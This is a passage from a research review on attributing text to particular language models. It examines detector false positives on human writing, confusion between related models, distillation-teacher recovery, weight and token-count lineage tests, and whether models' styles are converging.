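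The evidence on non-native writers is less consistent. *Who Wrote This?* (2026) describes a 2023 experiment in which seven detectors wrongly flagged an average of 61.3% of 91 English exam essays by non-native speakers as AI-generated, and warns that the result may not apply to current systems. In *Style as a Confound*, Park, Jeong and Kim (2026) ran 13 detectors on academic manuscripts that non-native writers wrote before ChatGPT's release. Binoculars flagged almost none, while a simple detector based on word ranks flagged all of them.

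Park and colleagues also tested versions that native speakers had edited. The edits lowered the false-positive rate of one detector, MAGE, from 16.7% to 7.6%, but raised Fast-DetectGPT's from 25.2% to 31.6%. If non-native phrasing were the main problem for every detector, editing should have lowered both rates. The study has no manuscripts by native writers, so it can't show whether non-native writers fared worse than native ones. To find out, a researcher would need to measure both groups' false-positive rates with the detector in question.

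How often human text is mistaken for machine text also depends on the kind of writing. Using a single threshold for three kinds of text, Janga and Zhan's log-likelihood detector flagged 13.2% of human-written 50-token passages from Wikipedia but 0.8% of those from news. Geng and colleagues' classifiers were highly accurate on the human class overall but fairly often mistook human abstracts for machine text.

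Human genres that are missing from the training data can be even harder to classify. Zeng and colleagues prove that if the training texts cover too little of human writing, a classifier can do almost perfectly on those texts and much worse on human writing in general. The proof doesn't show how common such classifiers are.

Colando and colleagues trained a classifier on whole student reports, then tested it on separate fifths of reports written before ChatGPT. It gave the middle fifth an average probability of 97.2% of being student writing, but the opening fifth only 32.6%. The students' introductions resembled expert writing, so a single label for both students and experts would probably have prevented many of these errors.

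*Who Wrote the Book?* includes a more extreme test, which trains classifiers on books by language models but none by people. The classifiers then had to recognize that books by ten human authors came from none of the known models. A method based on how predictability changes from word to word scored a perfect 1.00, while one based on word sequences scored 0.48 and a neural network called DeTeCtive scored 0.16. The human books were clearly different from the machine ones, but only some methods detected the difference without human examples.

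## Testing whether the confused models are related

Developers usually build a language model by reusing data and methods from earlier versions, training on the answers of existing models, or adapting models that other companies have published. Any of these practices could make two models write alike, and each should produce a different pattern of errors in a confusion matrix.

| Relation | What the models share | Errors to expect |
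|---|---|---|
| Versions of one family | A developer, much of the training data and sometimes weights | Between versions, in both directions |
| Teacher and student | The teacher's answers, which the student learned to imitate | Between student and teacher, and between two students of one teacher, even if different companies made them |
| Models fine-tuned from one base | Most of their weights | Between each model and the base, with fewer errors the more the later training changed it |

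When a test uses one label per family, similarity between two versions of Claude can't explain why a classifier confuses Claude with GPT. The confusion could come from a shared teacher or base model, because a company can train its model on a rival's answers or start from a rival's published weights.

### Versions of one family

Modarres and colleagues ran two-way tests on 15 pairs of models from the same family, using the 799 prompts and the features from their eight-family experiment. Guessing would be right 50% of the time.

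| Pair | Accuracy with combined features |
|---|---|
| Llama (six pairs from versions 3.1, 3.3 and 4) | 61.4–72.1% |
| Qwen3 8B and 14B | 62.3% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash and its July update | 66.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash and Flash-Lite | 70.5% |
| Qwen3 8B and 32B | 73.8% |
| Qwen3 14B and 32B | 75.0% |
| Gemma 4 26B and 31B | 78.4% |
| GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini | 79.4% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 and Sonnet 4 | 82.9% |
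| Mistral Small (January 2025) and Small 3.2 | 94.4% |

The eight-family accuracy of 81.4% isn't directly comparable because that test had more candidates. But a classifier that picks the right model out of eight has also ranked it above each of the other seven, so on an average pair from different families it should be right at least 81% of the time. If every text were equally difficult, the figure would be about 97%. Thirteen of the 15 pairs fall below this 81–97% range, so two models from the same family are usually harder to tell apart than two from different families. The two Mistral versions are an exception, and are probably about as easy to tell apart as models from different companies.

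Size made little difference among the Llama models. The hardest pair to tell apart was Llama 3.1 8B and 70B, which were released together, although one is nearly nine times as large as the other. Llama 4 Maverick, from a later generation, was easier to tell from either of them, at 71% and 72%. Size mattered more in Qwen3, where the 32B model was somewhat easier to distinguish from the two smaller ones. The figures for the six Llama pairs differ by up to three points in the paper's appendix, so small gaps between pairs mean little.

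Much of the difference between the Llama versions is in surface features. After the texts were paraphrased by GPT-4o mini and stripped of formatting, capitals and punctuation, accuracy on the six pairs dropped to between 55% and 60%.

An investigator who can choose what to ask a model may identify it much more accurately. *One Sequence Is Enough* identified the exact model from number sequences 92.7% of the time, even though the 51 candidates included several versions from some families. Related models can therefore differ in ways that hardly show in their ordinary prose.

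In *What LLMs Think When You Don't Tell Them What to Think About?*, Kwon and Zou (2026) gave 16 open models short openings that suggest no topic, such as "Actually,", and left out the hidden markers that normally separate turns in a chat. A logistic regression on embeddings of the resulting texts identified the right family 80.4% of the time but the right model only 49.6% of the time.

Those two scores have very different baselines. Seven of the 16 models belong to the Qwen family, so always answering "Qwen" would get the family right about 44% of the time, while guessing the model at random would be right 6% of the time. The distribution of errors is more useful. The classifier named the wrong model for 50.4% of texts but the wrong family for only 19.6%, so about 61% of its wrong answers were models from the correct family. If the errors had been spread evenly over the other 15 models, about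 28% would have been from the correct family.

Some of this similarity within families comes from subject matter. More than half of the texts from OpenAI's GPT-OSS models were about programming or mathematics, while Llama's most common category was literature. A classifier could recognise a family by its usual topics, but that clue disappears when every model receives the same request.

### Models fine-tuned from one base

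Modarres and colleagues also created relatives whose distance from each other they could control. They started with Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B and trained each on 1,200 worked mathematics problems, using two different problem collections in turn. The training left the original weights alone and learned a set of changes to add to them, a method called LoRA. The researchers then applied those changes at different strengths:

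weights of the copy = base weights + α × learned changes

The copy is identical to the base at α = 0 and fully fine-tuned at α = 1. Copies at seven values of α from 0.05 to 1 answered the same 799 general prompts as the base.

A classifier using only words and short character sequences distinguished a copy from its base 60.2% of the time for Llama and 70.5% for Qwen, averaged over all strengths and both collections. It could barely distinguish copies at neighbouring strengths, succeeding 51.5% of the time for Llama and 56.5% for Qwen. In tests with all the features, the Llama copies became steadily easier to tell from the base as α increased. Common descent predicts this pattern, and the experiment has unusually few confounding factors because only the strength of the change varied.

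The training was also light, and training on mathematics problems is unlikely to change much about how a model writes on other subjects. Heavier training can remove the similarity almost completely, as it did for the two copies of one Qwen model that Sun and colleagues trained on answers from Llama and Gemma. A shared base model is therefore a good explanation for a confusion only if the later training was light or was similar for both models.

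### Students of one teacher

DeepSeek has published several models that learned from its reasoning model R1. *ReasonOps* (Lee, Queen and Zou, 2026) includes two of them in a test of 12 models from six families. The test uses the models' reasoning traces, not their final answers, on problems in mathematics, science, programming and general knowledge.

Lee and colleagues looked mainly at how sentences begin. They sorted common openings into seven kinds of move, such as backtracking ("wait, no") and drawing a conclusion ("so the answer"). Their classifier used the frequency and order of these moves, together with the wording of the openings. It identified the right model for 79.9% of traces, compared with 8.3% for guessing.

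The classifier most often confused the two students of R1. It assigned 41% of the traces from the Llama-based student to the Qwen-based one, and 29% the other way round. It mistook Claude Haiku 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5 for each other 21% to 26% of the time, and two Kimi models 5% to 10% of the time. With 12 models there are 132 possible kinds of error, but the six within these three pairs account for slightly more than half of all mistakes.

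A common base can't explain the confusion between R1's two students, since one started from Llama and the other from Qwen. If the base had mattered more than the teacher, the classifier should often have mistaken the Qwen-based student for one of the three ordinary Qwen models in the test, but it rarely did. However, reasoning traces are full of stock phrases like "wait, let me check", so the students may be less alike in finished prose.

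Modarres and colleagues tested whether finished answers from three student models could be told apart from those of their teacher models. The Llama and Gemma pairs were about as hard to separate as versions of one family, but the Mistral pair was almost trivial to separate.

| Teacher | Student | Accuracy with combined features |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | Llama-3.1-Minitron 4B | 74.6% |
| Gemma 2 27B | Gemma 2 2B | 77.9% |
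| Mistral NeMo 12B | Mistral-NeMo-Minitron 8B | 99.6% |

The Mistral result is surprising because the two models are so closely related. NVIDIA made its Minitron models by cutting parts out of the teacher's network and retraining the rest to match the teacher's predictions, so teacher and student share both weights and training.

The Mistral pair is easy to tell apart, most likely because one of the two models repeats itself. Measures of length, layout, punctuation and repetition alone distinguished the pair 99.3% of the time. Removing the formatting, capitals and punctuation lowered this only to 98.4%, even though little except length and repetition was left to measure. Paraphrasing the original answers lowered it to 73%, although GPT-4o mini was told to keep each answer within about 15% of its original length. A paraphrase that kept the length but reduced the repetition would have this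 effect. Reading a few dozen answers from each model would show whether this explanation is right.

If that is right, the student may have inherited much of its teacher's style and still be easy to recognise because of one fault, its repetition. Repetition isn't the only difference, though, since accuracy was still 83% after paraphrasing and removing the surface clues.

### Recovering a known teacher

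The evidence so far comes from checking whether a classifier confuses models already known to be related. Ko and colleagues also tried the reverse, using a student's texts to find its teacher. They retrained ATLAS, which has an adapted language model for each candidate family, on texts from GPT, Claude and Gemini only. Then they gave 1,997 prompts to six public models whose makers name the teacher, and collected one text per prompt from each model.

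For every text, the program measured how much each family's adapted model improved on the original, unadapted one:

gain for family k = mean log-likelihood under family k's model − mean log-likelihood under the unadapted model

One family's model might predict everybody's writing slightly better, which would give that family an unfair advantage. Ko and colleagues corrected for this with texts from Mistral and Llama, which belong to none of the three families. They subtracted the average gain on those texts and divided by its standard deviation:

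z for family k = (gain − average gain on Mistral and Llama texts) ÷ standard deviation

Suppose a text has a gain of 0.30 for GPT and 0.25 for Claude. If the Mistral and Llama texts average 0.28 for GPT and 0.15 for Claude, each with a standard deviation of 0.05, then z is 0.4 for GPT and 2.0 for Claude. The program attributes the text to Claude because the Claude gain is more unusual.

The method found the right teacher for all six students.

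| Student's base | Stated teacher | GPT | Claude | Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | GPT-5.2 | **93.6%** | 5.3% | 1.1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | GPT-5 | **87.3%** | 11.9% | 0.8% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | Claude Opus 4.6 | 5.8% | **92.9%** | 1.3% |
| Qwen3.5-4B | Claude Opus | 23.0% | **76.4%** | 0.6% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 13.4% | 10.6% | **76.0%** |
| Qwen3-8B | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 30.6% | 6.1% | **63.3%** |

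Random guessing among three families would have a 1 in 729 chance of getting all six right. Qwen3-8B appears twice with different teachers, and most of its texts were attributed to GPT in one case and to Gemini in the other. Both versions have the same base, so the difference must come from the later training.

The test was fairly easy, however. Four of the six students learned from the same model versions that supplied ATLAS's training texts (GPT-5, Opus 4.6 and, for two of them, Gemini 2.5 Flash). One publisher, TeichAI, made five of the six. ATLAS got all six right, but with so few students the 95% interval for its long-run success rate is 61% to 100%. Ko and colleagues don't report how ATLAS would attribute texts from the base models before distillation. If Qwen3-8B, for example, already resembled GPT before distillation, the 93.6% would be less impressive.

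### Newer models with no stated teacher

Ko and colleagues then applied the method to 12 newer models whose developers haven't named a teacher, and to two older, smaller models for comparison. The last column shows the share of texts that the unadapted model predicted at least as well as any of the three adapted models.

| Model | Claude | GPT | Gemini | No improvement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax-M2.7 Turbo | 93.8% | 6.2% | 0.0% | 0.1% |
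| Kimi-K2.6 | 85.2% | 14.8% | 0.0% | 0.1% |
| GLM-5.2 | 84.7% | 15.2% | 0.1% | 0.0% |
| GLM-5.1 | 63.6% | 31.5% | 4.9% | 0.2% |
| MiniMax-M3 | 43.6% | 56.4% | 0.1% | 0.2% |
| Solar-Open2 | 40.0% | 59.2% | 0.8% | 1.0% |
| A.X-K2 | 37.2% | 62.6% | 0.2% | 0.2% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 27.8% | 41.5% | 30.6% | 0.4% |
| Motif-3 | 27.3% | 71.8% | 0.9% | 0.8% |
| K-EXAONE-2.0 | 26.1% | 72.6% | 1.4% | 1.5% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 9.3% | 90.6% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
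| Grok-4.7 | 7.8% | 92.2% | 0.1% | 0.2% |
| Falcon3-7B (comparison) | 23.2% | 40.6% | 36.2% | 68.2% |
| Granite-3.0-8B (comparison) | 18.7% | 37.7% | 43.7% | 74.6% |

Several of these shares are as high as those of the known students. Ko and colleagues report that GLM-5.2, Kimi-K2.6 and MiniMax-M2.7 resemble Claude, and that DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Grok-4.7 resemble GPT, but they don't assume that these models were distilled from Claude or GPT.

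Caution is warranted because the program had to choose GPT, Claude or Gemini for every text. Even if a model had learned from none of the three, all its texts would be divided among them, and one family would usually get the largest share. If the model had learned from DeepSeek, for example, the program would pick whichever of the three wrote most like DeepSeek.

The last column is meant to catch such cases, and does for Falcon and Granite, but it is a poor measure of descent. It ranges from 0.6% to 30.2% among the known students, and most of the newer models fit the three families better than any known student does. The adapted models learned how GPT, Claude and Gemini write, but they also learned what a short news article or product review written to these instructions looks like, so any capable model that follows the same instructions would probably be easier to predict, whoever trained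 it.

Falcon and Granite are also weak controls, because they are much smaller and older than the suspected models. Neither had more than 44% of its texts assigned to one family, but with only two such models, the 95% interval for how often an unrelated model would strongly resemble one family is 0% to 66%. A convincing control would be a large, recent model known not to have learned from any of the three. Such a model may be hard to find now that so much text on the web comes from chatbots.

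ATLAS may also tend to assign texts from new models in general to Claude. In the five-family test, it often assigned texts from later Gemini and GPT versions to Claude, so a model can drift towards what ATLAS has learned as "Claude" without any evidence that the model learned from Claude. That test used different scoring, so the drift may be larger or smaller here. Running the later GPT and Gemini versions through the three-family test would show how much of the resemblance is due to this drift, but Ko and colleagues don't report doing so.

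The family a model resembles can also change abruptly between versions from the same developer. MiniMax-M2.7 Turbo had 94% of its texts assigned to Claude, but MiniMax-M3 had 56% assigned to GPT. DeepSeek-V3.2's texts were divided among all three families, while DeepSeek-V4-Pro's were almost all assigned to GPT. New training data from a different teacher model could cause such a change, but so could any other training change that affects style. Models can also develop similar writing habits without a common ancestor or teacher.

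### What token counts and weights can show

A company that resells access to a model may not reveal which one it uses. Chen (2026), in *Token Counts Are Not Model Lineage*, tested a simple way to find out. Many services report how many tokens a request contained. If two services use the same tokenizer (the program that splits text into tokens) and wrap requests in the same way, their counts for the same requests should match or differ by a constant. For example, counts of 10, 25 and 40 from one service and 14, 29 and 44 from the other differ by four, which could be the length of a hidden instruction.

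Chen sent 30 texts to each of 24 pairs of models and scored each pair by the share of texts that showed its most common difference. In the first 12 pairs, a threshold of 0.725 perfectly separated same-family pairs from unrelated ones. Only six of the other 12 pairs could be scored, because of rate limits, account settings and missing counts. The method correctly rejected both unrelated pairs but recognised only two of the four same-family pairs.

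One of the missed pairs, the dated releases of DeepSeek V4 Flash and V4 Pro from July and August 2026, scored 0.43. The undated releases of the same two models had scored 0.79 in the first half of the study. A high score is good evidence that two services share a tokenizer and a request format, but it doesn't show that their models share weights. A low score doesn't show that the models are unrelated.

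Weights provide much more direct evidence when both developers have published them. Chen, Shang and Liu (2026), in *Who Built This Model?*, distinguish models with independent origins, models of different sizes from one series, and models fine-tuned from the same base. A language model consists of many layers, each with several large tables of weights. For each table W, the researchers calculate one number:

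t(W) = √(sum of the squares of all the weights in W)

They list these numbers from the first layer to the last and measure how closely the lists from two models rise and fall together. If one model had values of 10, 12 and 15 in its three layers and the other had 20, 24 and 30, the correlation would be 1, the maximum, because correlation ignores the overall size of the values. If the models have different numbers of layers, the method stretches the shorter list to match the longer one. The final score is the average correlation over seven kinds of table.

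Chen and colleagues tested this score on more than 110 pairs of models. It completely separated models with a shared base from models that only belonged to the same series. It also distinguished models in the same series from independent ones better than earlier methods, some of which were close to guessing. A second measure compares the directions in which the weights vary and can detect differences in how developers later trained models from the same base.

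Comparing weights could therefore establish whether two confused models started from the same base. It is much less useful for identifying a teacher, because a student trained on another model's answers keeps the structure of its own base. R1's Llama-based student should have weights similar to Llama's, although its reasoning reads like that of the Qwen-based student. The developers of Claude, GPT and Gemini also keep their weights private. Even if they published them, a comparison with GLM-5.2 or Kimi-K2.6 could reveal copied weights but would probably miss training on another model's answers.

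### What developers know about copied answers

Some developers disclose which model's outputs they trained on. DeepSeek did this for the models it trained on R1's outputs, and the developers of the six test models used by Ko and colleagues did it on their download pages. Developers have also complained of copying without permission. Ko and colleagues cite Anthropic's September 2026 report on AI misuse as a source on recent incidents in which others reused leading models' outputs.

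A company like Anthropic has account records that outside researchers lack. These can show who requested unusually large numbers of answers and what they asked, but not what happened to the answers afterwards. Textual resemblance may show that a model writes like Claude without showing how it came to do so. The records and the resemblance together would make a stronger case than either alone, particularly if the resemblance first appeared in a version trained soon after the requests. Proof would still have to come from the suspected developer's training data.

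Occasionally a model's output seems to include a piece of that data. When Kwon and Zou let DeepSeek models write freely, one output was a record in a format often used for training chatbots. It contained a mathematics question labelled as from a human and a solution labelled as from GPT. Kwon and Zou say the model may have memorised a real training example or made up a plausible one. Even a real example wouldn't prove that DeepSeek itself had collected answers from OpenAI's models, because people have published many such conversations online.

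## Testing whether the writing task hides the differences

A classifier can also confuse models that share no known teacher or base model. One possible reason is that the models have converged on a similar style because developers train them on much the same data with much the same methods. Another is that the writing task constrains them. For example, a model correcting a paragraph can change only a little of it, so even two models with very different habits would return nearly the same text.

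A classifier should confuse the models on any writing task if they have converged. If the task is hiding their differences, the same models should become easy to tell apart when a task leaves the content and wording open.

### Two thousand rewritten abstracts

Geng and colleagues found a lot of confusion between model families. They took 2,000 abstracts of scientific papers from January to October 2022, before ChatGPT's release, and had GPT, DeepSeek, Gemini and Claude models rewrite them. They used a short prompt to ask only for a revision, and a long one to tell the model to act as an editor for a leading journal and improve the grammar, tone, clarity and vocabulary without changing the scientific meaning, formulas or correct technical terms.

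To compare generations, they chose an older and a newer model from each family.

| Family | Older model | Newer model |
|---|---|---|
| GPT | GPT-3.5 (late 2022) | GPT-5 nano (August 2025) |
| DeepSeek | V3 (December 2024) | V3.2 (December 2025) |
| Gemini | 2.5 Flash (June 2025) | 3 Flash (December 2025) |
| Claude | 3 Haiku (March 2024) | Haiku 4.5 (October 2025) |

Using Sun and colleagues' method, they then fine-tuned three networks (BERT, GPT-2 and T5) to tell apart the families in each pair, and all four families at once. The figures below are averages over the three networks and two prompts.

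| Candidates | Older models | Newer models |
|---|---|---|
| GPT and DeepSeek | 86% | 83% |
| GPT and Gemini | 90% | 91% |
| GPT and Claude | 93% | 84% |
| DeepSeek and Gemini | 73% | 83% |
| DeepSeek and Claude | 89% | 67% |
| Gemini and Claude | 92% | 85% |
| All four | 74% | 62% |

Guessing would be right 50% of the time for a pair and 25% of the time for four families. The true accuracies are probably slightly lower than the reported ones, because Geng and colleagues tried several training settings and reported the one that did best on the test texts.

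Much of the gap between the pairwise and four-way results comes from having more candidates to choose from. The newer pairs average 82% accuracy. If every text were equally difficult, the formula for longer lists would predict 55% for four families, so a drop to 62% in the four-way test is unsurprising.

The score fell from 74% to 62% between generations, and the only pairs that became much harder to separate include Claude. The largest fall by far was 22 points, between Claude and DeepSeek. Judging by the percentages, each pair had about 364 test abstracts, so each result is uncertain by three to five points and chance can't explain a fall that large. Geng and colleagues suggest that the differences between models may be narrowing, but general convergence should have made every pair harder to separate. GPT and Gemini are as easy to tell apart as before, and DeepSeek and Gemini have become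 ten points easier.

The two sets of models also differ in ways that have little to do with convergence. The older models came out across a span of two and a half years, and the newer ones within about five months. Models from the same period may be harder to tell apart. DeepSeek V3 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, the older pair that is hardest to tell apart, are the two most recent models in that set. The sets also differ in model size and tier. GPT-3.5 was the model behind the original ChatGPT, while GPT-5 nano is the smallest model of its generation.

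The newer models also kept more of the original wording, as measured by ROUGE, which scores how much two texts overlap in words and phrases. When two models keep more of the same human sentences, their abstracts become more similar even if the models' own habits haven't converged, which could account for part of the fall.

The two prompts give a rough check on the constraint explanation, because the long one encourages deeper editing. With the older models, four-way accuracy was 77% with the long prompt and 71% with the short one, as the explanation predicts. With the newer models, it was 62% with both. But the long prompt also requires every model to write in the same formal, concise style, which could cancel out any gain in accuracy from deeper editing.

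### Real abstracts taken for machine text

In another test, Geng and colleagues added the original abstracts as a human class. The other six classes were GPT-3.5, GPT-4o mini, GPT-5 nano, DeepSeek, Gemini and Claude, with the last three each combining several versions. The classifiers' accuracy ranged from 56% with GPT-2 to 73% with LLM2Vec, compared with 14% for random guessing.

The classifiers mistook between 16% and 31% of the real abstracts for machine text, but labelled only 2% to 4.5% of the machine abstracts as real. Part of this imbalance arises because there are six machine labels and only one label for real abstracts. A classifier that picks at random when an abstract is equally typical of all seven classes will choose a machine label six times out of seven.

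Human writing was probably harder to recognise here than in most tests because the rewritten abstracts contain a lot of human wording. Desai and colleagues found a similar effect when they asked Claude Fable 5.2 who had written the prose in 860 documents. It recognised 96.5% of the texts that a model had both planned and written, but only 81.2% of those in which the ideas were a person's and a model had written, rewritten or polished the prose.

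The seven-way test is less useful for comparing families because each GPT class contained one model, while the Claude and DeepSeek classes combined versions that may write quite differently. This mixing probably lowered recall for Claude and DeepSeek, which was 58% and 49% with LLM2Vec, compared with 76% to 87% for the three GPT models.

Because of the errors on real abstracts, Geng and colleagues used word counts to estimate how much scientists use each model. Suppose people use a word ten times per 10,000 words and a model uses it five times. If its rate in new abstracts has fallen to nine, the model could have written a fifth of the text. One word isn't enough to identify the model if two models both use it less often than people do, so the method combines 2,741 words and finds the mixture of models that best fits all their rates. It relies on words that the models use at different rates,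 such as "furthermore", which every model in the study except GPT-5 nano used heavily.

The estimates are close to zero before ChatGPT's release, as expected. The share of text resembling GPT-3.5's then rises and later falls, which fits the move to newer models. Even light rewriting therefore leaves differences that can be detected across thousands of abstracts, although a single abstract often contains too few to identify the model.

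### The case for convergence

Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) argue in *Artificial Hivemind* that different models "converge on similar ideas with minor variations in phrasing". They collected 26,000 open-ended requests people had made to chatbots and gave 100 of them to more than 70 models, each of which answered every request 50 times. They report results for 25 of the models in detail.

They compared the answers' embeddings by cosine similarity, which is 1 when two embeddings point in the same direction. Answers from two different models had an average similarity of 0.71 to 0.82, depending on the models. Random pairs of answers from the whole collection scored between 0.1 and 0.2.

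Some answers even used the same wording. DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o both wrote "Elevate your iPhone with our" when asked to describe a collection of iPhone cases. When asked for a metaphor about time, most models compared it to a river.

Jiang and colleagues also found that the 50 most similar answers to each request came from about eight models on average. If every model had its own distinct way of answering, all 50 would have come from one model. They don't establish why different models give similar answers, but suggest that developers may share sources of data or train on text that other models wrote.

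*Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts* looks for convergence in grammar. It gave models the first 500 words of a human text, asked them to continue in the same style, and compared the result with the real continuation on six scales developed by the linguist Douglas Biber. Each scale is based on features that tend to occur together, such as past-tense verbs and third-person pronouns, which both indicate narrative.

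Most models drifted towards dense information and explicit references and away from conversational and abstract styles. These shared tendencies are the study's "stylistic attractors". The size of the drift varied, though, and some models copied the original style closely. According to the study, each model also has its own way of writing, or "aidiolect", so models can share attractors and still be distinguishable.

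*More Aligned, Less Diverse?* (2026) found that newer models trained to follow instructions used a narrower range of grammar and vocabulary in news text than human journalists or models from before 2023. This doesn't show that the newer models resemble one another. A model that always writes in the same narrow style may be easier to recognise if other models have different narrow styles.

### Similar answers that are easy to tell apart

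The baseline in *Artificial Hivemind* makes the similarity look more striking than it is, because it uses random answers, which mostly concern different subjects. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) used a stricter comparison between answers to the same request that express different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief. Even these answers had a median similarity of 0.70 to 0.72.

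Some convergence remained. Between 20% and 32% of the pairs with different ideas had a similarity above 0.8, compared with 61% of the same-request pairs in one of Jiang and colleagues' tests. The river metaphor appeared in 90% of the original answers that Schaeffer and colleagues re-examined. But neither study included human answers for comparison, and people asked for a metaphor about time might also choose a river.

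For attribution, the larger problem is that a classifier can separate two sources even when their similarity is high. Suppose every text by A has the embedding (10, 1) and every text by B has (10, −1). The cosine similarity between them is 0.98, but the sign of the second number always identifies the source. The first number could represent the subject, which all the answers to a request share.

Real answers show a similar pattern. Modarres and colleagues took about 400 of their 799 prompts from Jiang and colleagues' collection, in two samples. When they held out each sample in turn and trained a classifier on the rest of their prompts, it identified which of eight models had written an answer 84% of the time for one sample and 81% for the other. Their models were mostly newer than those in *Artificial Hivemind*, but the prompts from that collection gave them the same kind of freedom. Models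 can evidently use the same metaphor and still write recognisably different sentences about it.

Similarity scores can also conflict. *A Comprehensive Analysis of Large Language Model Outputs* (Smith, Bouadjenek and colleagues, 2025) compared 12 models' responses to about 5,000 prompts. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 were one of the least similar pairs when the researchers compared words, but their BERT embeddings were similar, and the classifier mainly confused closely related models such as these two. Some of the difference in wording may come from length, because the researchers limited GPT-4 to 250 tokens and set no limit for GPT-3.5. Training a classifier is a safer way to find out whether it will confuse two sources than relying on a similarity score.

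### What models do with more freedom

The strongest evidence against general convergence comes from free writing. In Desai and colleagues' test, models wrote from only a story prompt, a brief for an opinion piece, or the topic and length of a news article. On texts from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon each identified the right lab about 98% of the time, nearly matching Claude Fable 5.2.

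The detectors' explanations help show why rewriting is harder to attribute. GPT's news articles pointed out gaps in the evidence and avoided inventing details, while Gemini's made up named sources and quotations. Claude's stories returned to the same images and ended quietly. A model correcting someone else's abstract has no opportunity to do any of this. The detectors also associated spaced dashes with Claude, and a mixture of straight and curly quotation marks with Gemini. These explanations may not describe how the detectors reached their answers, but Opus and Argon largely agreed on them.

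Giving models more freedom in a writing task doesn't always make them easier to tell apart. In free-writing tasks, the three detectors attributed at least 89% of the texts by Moonshot's Kimi K3 and Zhipu's GLM-5.3 to Claude, so constraint is a poor explanation for the confusion. Fable had correctly named Moonshot for 93% of the texts by the earlier Kimi K2.5 and 77% of those by K2.6, so K3 seems to have moved closer to Claude. The detectors may also default to a familiar name when they don't know a new model, but they noticed the same dry wit in K3's texts as in Claude's, and much less of it in texts by earlier Kimi models. Distillation is one possible cause, and a resemblance between two particular models is little evidence that all models are converging.

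### How much evidence a text contains

A short text can hide differences in much the same way as a restrictive task. Each word gives a small amount of evidence for one source or another, mixed with a lot of chance variation. If the words are independent, the useful evidence grows in proportion to the number of words and the chance variation only with its square root. A classifier choosing between two sources should then have an accuracy of

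Φ(z√(n ÷ n₀))

at n words, where Φ again gives the share of a bell curve below a value, and z is chosen to match the accuracy at some known length n₀. If the classifier is right 70% of the time at 50 words, z is 0.52, and the formula predicts:

| Words | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| 50 | 70% |
| 100 | 77% |
| 200 | 85% |
| 400 | 93% |
| 800 | 98% |

These figures are only a guide, because real words aren't independent and a stock opening can give more evidence of the source than a hundred ordinary words. But accuracy does rise with length in practice. Modarres and colleagues measured this by taking answers of at least 400 words and cutting the same answers to different lengths, so that longer texts wouldn't be easier to attribute only because they answered different kinds of prompt.

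The formula also helps explain the results for the rewritten abstracts. If a model keeps three-quarters of a 200-word abstract, it chooses only about 50 of the words itself, so the abstract contains roughly as much evidence as 50 words of free writing. Accuracy in the example would then be 70% instead of 85%. This slightly understates the evidence, because which words the model keeps may also help identify it.

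Accuracy averages 82% on Geng and colleagues' newer pairs. If those models kept three-quarters of the words, the formula predicts about 97% accuracy for free writing of the same length. That is close to the 99.0% Sun and colleagues achieved for pairs of chat models, although those models' answers could also be longer. The three-quarters figure is an assumption, but the constrained writing task could plausibly explain most of the gap between the two studies.

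Short length alone can't explain why some sources are hard to tell apart, since the best classifiers separate the five families in MAABench almost perfectly on texts that are also short. For the same number of words, a text contains more evidence of which model wrote it when the model had to supply most of the content itself.

### The same models on different tasks

So far, the freer and more restrictive tasks have come from different studies, with different models and classifiers. Modarres and colleagues come closest to a direct test. They chose five tasks, had GPT-5.6 Sol draft 40 prompts for each, checked the drafts, and gave the prompts to the same eight models. In the rewriting task, the models had to preserve a passage's central meaning. In the source synthesis task, they had to combine four notes into one answer. Modarres and colleagues trained the classifier on the other prompt sets,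 so its training data included none of these 200 prompts.

| Task | All features | Embedding alone | Embedding minus the prompt's average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Argument and advice | 95.3% | 72.2% | 93.8% |
| Creative writing | 87.8% | 68.8% | 92.2% |
| Explanation | 84.7% | 55.0% | 86.6% |
| Source synthesis | 39.4% | 26.3% | 53.1% |
| Rewriting | 35.9% | 30.3% | 48.8% |

Random guessing would be right 12.5% of the time. Accuracy with all the features was 59 percentage points lower for rewriting than for argument and advice, although the same models were used for both. Convergence between models can't explain this gap, because changing the prompt doesn't make the models themselves more alike.

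The last column shows that the restrictive tasks partly hide differences that still exist. Subtracting each prompt's average embedding, which removes much of the supplied text's effect, raised accuracy on source synthesis from 26.3% to 53.1%. But accuracy on rewriting remained far below accuracy on argument and advice after the same correction, so the models also seem to differ less when they rewrite.

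The effect varies greatly by model. In source synthesis, the classifier recognised every answer by Claude Haiku 4.5 and 90% of those by Llama 4 Maverick, but only 15% of those by GPT-4.1. Some models may have habits that show even in a restrictive task, or the classifier may have answered "Claude" and "Llama" too often when its usual clues were missing. Modarres and colleagues report recall but not precision for each model on these tasks, so it is hard to tell which explanation is right.

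Some of the gap between tasks may come from the classifier's training. If it saw few rewritten passages, it may have missed clues that matter only in rewriting. Holding out a whole prompt set from training lowered average accuracy from 81.4% to 75.5%. That drop of about six points is small compared with the 59-point gap between tasks, but it could be larger for an unusual task. Some of the gap may also come from length, if rewritten passages were shorter than the other answers.

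### An experiment to separate the two explanations

A better experiment would use the same abstracts at every level of freedom. Each model would proofread an abstract, rewrite it thoroughly, write a new one from a list of its findings, and write another from the title alone. The researcher would ask for the same length each time and train a separate classifier for each level on the same number of texts. All versions of an abstract would go in the same set, either training or test.

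The test should include an older and a newer model from each family. The models should match as closely as possible in size and tier, and those in the same generation should have similar release dates. The two explanations then predict different results.

| Comparison | If models have converged | If the task hides the differences |
|---|---|---|
| Proofreading | Low accuracy | Low accuracy |
| Writing from a title | Accuracy still low | High accuracy |
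| Newer models compared with older ones | Lower accuracy at every level | Lower accuracy mainly where newer models change fewer words |

Low attribution accuracy on proofreading alone would not show whether the sources write alike or the task hides their differences. The researcher should also record how many words each model changed, since one may edit lightly while another rewrites the whole text.

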